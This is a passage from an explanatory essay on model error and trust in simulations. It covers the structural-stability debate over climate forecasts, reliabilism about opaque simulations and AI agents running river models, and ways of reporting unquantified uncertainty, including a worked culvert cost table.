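One example shows that a small structural error can ruin a forecast, but not how often this happens. For the general case, Frigg and colleagues turn to structural stability. A system is structurally stable if a small enough change in its equations changes its trajectories only a little. This is normal in systems with two variables that change continuously, but not in higher dimensions. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale found a whole region of higher-dimensional systems that no structurally stable system can approximate. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should have to show that the model is structurally stable. They admit that the last step, from instability to bad probability forecasts, is plausible but not rigorously proved.

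The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in two papers. In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) ask how far the argument is meant to apply, and take its likely target to be at least some present-day climate modelling. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) describe it as an argument by analogy from the pond to climate models, and look for differences that weaken the analogy.

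One difference is whether the system amplifies small errors or damps them. Suppose the catchment in the one-store model loses 0.5 mm a day through a crack in the rock that the model omits. The modelled store becomes too full, and the gap grows by 0.5 mm a day. But a fuller store also drains faster, which removes a tenth of the gap each day, so the gap never exceeds 5 mm and the flow is never wrong by more than 0.5 mm. A small structural error remains small in this model, however long it runs. (A dam is a large structural error, and damping doesn't help with that.)

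How far a model can be trusted also depends on what it is used to predict. The apprentice tries to forecast the density in a particular week. A climate projection usually concerns averages over decades, which may be accurate despite errors that ruin the forecast for any single day. The pond example gives some support for this. When Frigg and colleagues continued their first test to 16 and 32 weeks, the two sets of probabilities became similar again, because both had spread out towards the pond's long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues reply that different laws need not have similar long-run patterns, and that the climate has no fixed pattern to settle into.

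In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg accept that model error sometimes seems to destroy a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but they consider the logistic example atypical. Chaos has a rate, because small differences grow exponentially, whereas a lack of structural stability means only that the overall pattern of trajectories changes in kind when the equations change slightly. It doesn't determine how far apart two forecasts will be, or when. The paper concludes that modellers have to judge each case separately.

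The pond illustrates their point. Both laws rise from 0 to a peak of 1 and fall back to 0, and by a standard theorem about one-humped maps of this kind, they are equivalent in the sense that structural stability uses, meaning that a continuous relabelling of the densities turns one law into the other. Their forecasts diverged anyway. So a proof that the pond's dynamics stay equivalent under such a change would not have protected the casino, and in other systems a failure of that equivalence need not cause such losses.

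In a review of the dispute, Lam observes that both sides consider structural error a real worry in some cases and disagree mainly about how many. Lam argues that stability is relevant because a change in the pattern of trajectories can make a projection unreliable, but adds that requiring strict structural stability might disqualify most climate models. Modellers should check whether the particular projection they want is stable enough for its purpose. Strict proofs of stability are not yet possible because climate models have far too many variables.

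Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, replied that the criticisms fail. They restated their claim to say that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can produce probabilities for decisions.

Frigg and colleagues are right that a small error in a model's equations can produce a large error in its forecast, and that probabilities from a single model can be badly misleading. They have not shown that this usually happens. Their target is also narrower than their general argument suggests. They object to projections such as the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080, which the UK's 2009 climate projections aimed to provide, but say this casts no doubt on human-caused warming. They also grant that some broad features of a system are predictable.

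A practical test follows from Lam's position. A modeller can make a small, plausible change to the equations, rerun the whole ensemble and check whether the new range still overlaps the old one at the time of interest. In the pond example, the ranges would overlap at week four but not at week eight, so a user would know roughly when to stop relying on the forecast. An AI agent can run this test with little effort. The test measures only how the forecast responds to the changes someone tried, so a stable result is weaker evidence than an unstable one.

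### Trust based on a reliable record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that researchers can trust a large simulation even when it performs too many calculations for anyone to follow, a condition philosophers call epistemic opacity. They draw on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman, in which a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. In their version, computational reliabilism, a researcher may trust a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

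Much of our trust in weather forecasts comes from their track record. Few people who use forecasts know the equations behind them, but forecasters can compare every forecast with the next day's weather, so the record is long and covers the question people ask. Puy and colleagues point out that the weather behaves like a closed system over short periods, which makes forecast errors measurable.

An agent's record may not offer the same kind of support. Li and colleagues scored river runs on whether they finished and how well they fitted the gauge. The best agents succeeded in 84% of their runs, but a run whose soil parameters compensate for missing dams would also count as a success.

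It helps to split the chance of a right answer into two parts:

P(right answer) = P(the run is correct) × P(the model is adequate for the question, given a correct run)

Suppose an agent runs the model correctly 84% of the time, and the model is adequate for half of the questions that users bring. Then 42% of the answers are right for sound reasons. An agent that never made an operational error would raise this figure only to 50%. The agent's record is good evidence of how reliably it runs the model, but almost no evidence of whether the model is adequate for a user's question.

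Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. Any result can be described as the product of many processes, and those processes have different records. VIC's simulated flow for Bengbu came from "VIC with default settings in the Huai River basin", which scored well at two of three stations. It also came from "VIC with default settings in a heavily altered catchment", which did badly in the study's one clear case, Bengbu itself. Choosing the relevant process requires judging that dams matter, which is the kind of knowledge about structure that the record was supposed to make unnecessary.

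Durán and Formanek have a partial answer, because their list includes expert knowledge, validation and robustness tests as well as past success. An agent can get some of this support from the experts who wrote its tools and procedures, and it can run robustness tests itself. Together, the four sources give the least support where the model's builders, its testers and the agent have all left out the same thing.

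A record would count towards the second factor if the agent stated its forecasts before the observations came in, for a kind of question named in advance, and a person scored the answers to those questions instead of the fit to the calibration data. Such a record takes time to build. Ten correct forecasts out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 69%, and it takes 36 in a row to raise the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval above 90%. Both figures assume that the forecasts are independent, and forecasts for one river aren't, because the same dam affects them all. No such record can exist yet for questions about the 2050s.

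### Stating a result when the uncertainty has no number

Readers rarely see this uncertainty. Puy and colleagues used machine learning to extract claims from about 755,000 abstracts in 14 fields, then counted the words expressing confidence and doubt. Water-modelling abstracts favoured confident words more than astrophysics abstracts did, and used more numbers to support their claims than even those in thermodynamics. Most of the 2,942 water-modelling papers they examined presented their results as conclusive, and few gave ranges or error margins. Abstracts are short, so the papers may express some doubts later, but many people read only the abstract.

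One remedy is to state the result as conditional on the assumption most likely to fail, in the same sentence as the number. The earlier range for the one-store model then becomes: "If no dam or diversion affects the river, the flow on day two will be between 9.8 and 14.2 mm." Unlike the bare range, this claim remains true for the river below the dam. A list of every assumption would bury the important one, so the modeller should include only those that change the answer. An agent that calibrated VIC at Bengbu could report the fit and add that the soil parameters may be compensating for reservoirs, so nobody should use the run for a different climate or for the runoff of a single grid cell. But conditions tend to get lost when people quote the number, and a program that reads only the number never receives them.

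A modeller can also widen the range, as the IPCC did when it gave its models' 90% range a probability of only 66%. Frigg and colleagues tried a version of this in their casino, which set its odds as if no outcome had a probability below a fixed floor. With a floor of 0.2, an outcome with a model probability of 0.01 paid 5 times the stake instead of 100. Only two gamblers still won with a floor of 0.05, one with 0.1, and none with 0.2.

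The resulting numbers are no longer probabilities. If the model gives rain a 95% chance, the floor of 0.2 raises "no rain" from 5% to 20%, and the two add up to 115%. Frigg and colleagues accept this, and suggest treating the size of the floor as a measure of how inadequate the model is. They could try several floors because they knew the pond's true law, but a modeller with a real river would need a long record of scored forecasts to check the choice. A wider range would not have fixed the pond forecast for week eight either, since the apprentice could have doubled its width and still missed the true range.

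The remaining option is to leave the uncertainty unquantified and look for a choice that works acceptably under several model structures. Planners call this robust decision making. Suppose a town must build a culvert for a storm like the one in the example. Each millimetre per day of capacity costs £10,000, and a flood that exceeds the capacity causes £200,000 of damage. The table gives the total cost, in thousands of pounds, under the three drainage formulas from the earlier comparison and under a dam that releases a steady 5 mm.

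| Capacity (mm per day) | Q = 0.1·S (peak 12.0) | Q = 0.001·S² (peak 14.4) | Q = 0.2·(S − 50) (peak 14.0) | Dam upstream (flow 5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 260 | 260 | 260 | 60 |
| 13 | 130 | 330 | 330 | 130 |
| 15 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

A user who ran only the one-store model would choose 13 mm, slightly above its peak, and that choice has the worst outcome in the table. The 15 mm culvert is the cheapest in only two of the four columns, but it never costs more than £150,000. The town doesn't need an exact probability for the dam either. On average, the 6 mm culvert is cheaper than the 15 mm one only if the chance of a dam is above 55%, and someone who can't estimate that chance exactly may still be able to judge whether it is above that threshold.

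The method covers only the model structures that somebody thought to include in the table, and adding one extreme model can change which choice looks safest. It can also lead the town to overspend. If there is a dam upstream, the 15 mm culvert costs £90,000 more than the town needed to spend, so the town should check a map for a dam before paying for it.
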